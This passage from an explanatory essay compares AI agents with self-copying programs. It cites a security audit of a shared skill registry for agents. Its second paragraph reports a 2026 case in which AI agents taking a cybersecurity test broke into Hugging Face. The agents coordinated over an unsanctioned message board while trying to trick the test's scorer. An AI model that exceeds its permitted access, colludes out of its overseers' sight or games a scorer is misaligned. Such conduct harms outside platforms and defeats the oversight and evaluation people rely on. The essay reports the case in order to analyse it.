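The comparison is stronger in other respects. People can copy AI agents exactly, the copies may share computing resources, and their rules have gaps. Agents can also run code that others wrote. Sheth and colleagues report that ClawHub, a registry where OpenClaw users share add-ons called skills, grew to more than 5,400 skills within 60 days of OpenClaw's launch, and that a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities. A popular skill spreads to many agents, much as useful code spread in Tierra, but skills do not copy themselves and spread only when people choose to install them.

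The best-known recent case of agents working together to get around their limits took place during a scored test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the research nonprofit METR, describes how the agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate the attack. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the agents broke in as part of their research into how to trick the test's automated scorer, so the case is an example of gaming a score and not evidence about worlds without one.
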